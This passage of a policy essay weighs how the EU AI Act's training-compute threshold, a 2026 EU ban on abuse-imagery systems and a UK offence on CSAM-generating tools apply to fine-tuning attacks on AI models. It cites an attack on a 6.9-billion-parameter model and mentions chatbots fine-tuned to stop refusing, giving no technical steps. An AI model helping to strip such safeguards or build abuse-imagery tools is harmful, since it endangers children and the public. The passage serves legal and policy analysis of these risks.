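O'Brien and colleagues' attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model used 305 million tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 138 billion tokens, so the one-third threshold is 46 billion. Their attack was much longer than most, but it would have to be about 150 times longer to exceed the threshold. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies the paperwork of a large developer, but it measures the amount of training rather than how dangerous the resulting model is.

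Laws against particular uses address these attacks better. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 bans AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate imagery of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, the National Law Review reported that July. It should cover companies that sell "undressing" applications in the EU, whichever model they use and however little training they did. It may have less effect on individuals, because the Act generally doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

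The UK offence, which the government introduced in the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, goes further in that respect. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. A person who fine-tunes an image model for this purpose would commit the offence even if they never shared the model or made a picture with it. Prosecutors would still have to show what the tool was designed for, which should be easier for an image model trained on abuse material than for a general chatbot that has only been trained to stop refusing requests.

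Both laws will be easier to enforce against people who share or sell than against people who work alone. A seller has to advertise, take payments and keep a service running, all of which leave evidence that investigators can follow. Someone who publishes a model openly may leave an account name and a history of other uploads. A person who fine-tunes a model at home and tells nobody may break the same law, but the police will usually find out only through other evidence, such as images the person traded or a computer they seized in another case.

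The threat of punishment may still deter some people, but it is less likely to deter someone who is planning a biological attack and already risks a much longer sentence. The first visible sign of such an attack may be an order for laboratory materials, which the supplier can check without knowing that an AI model was involved.
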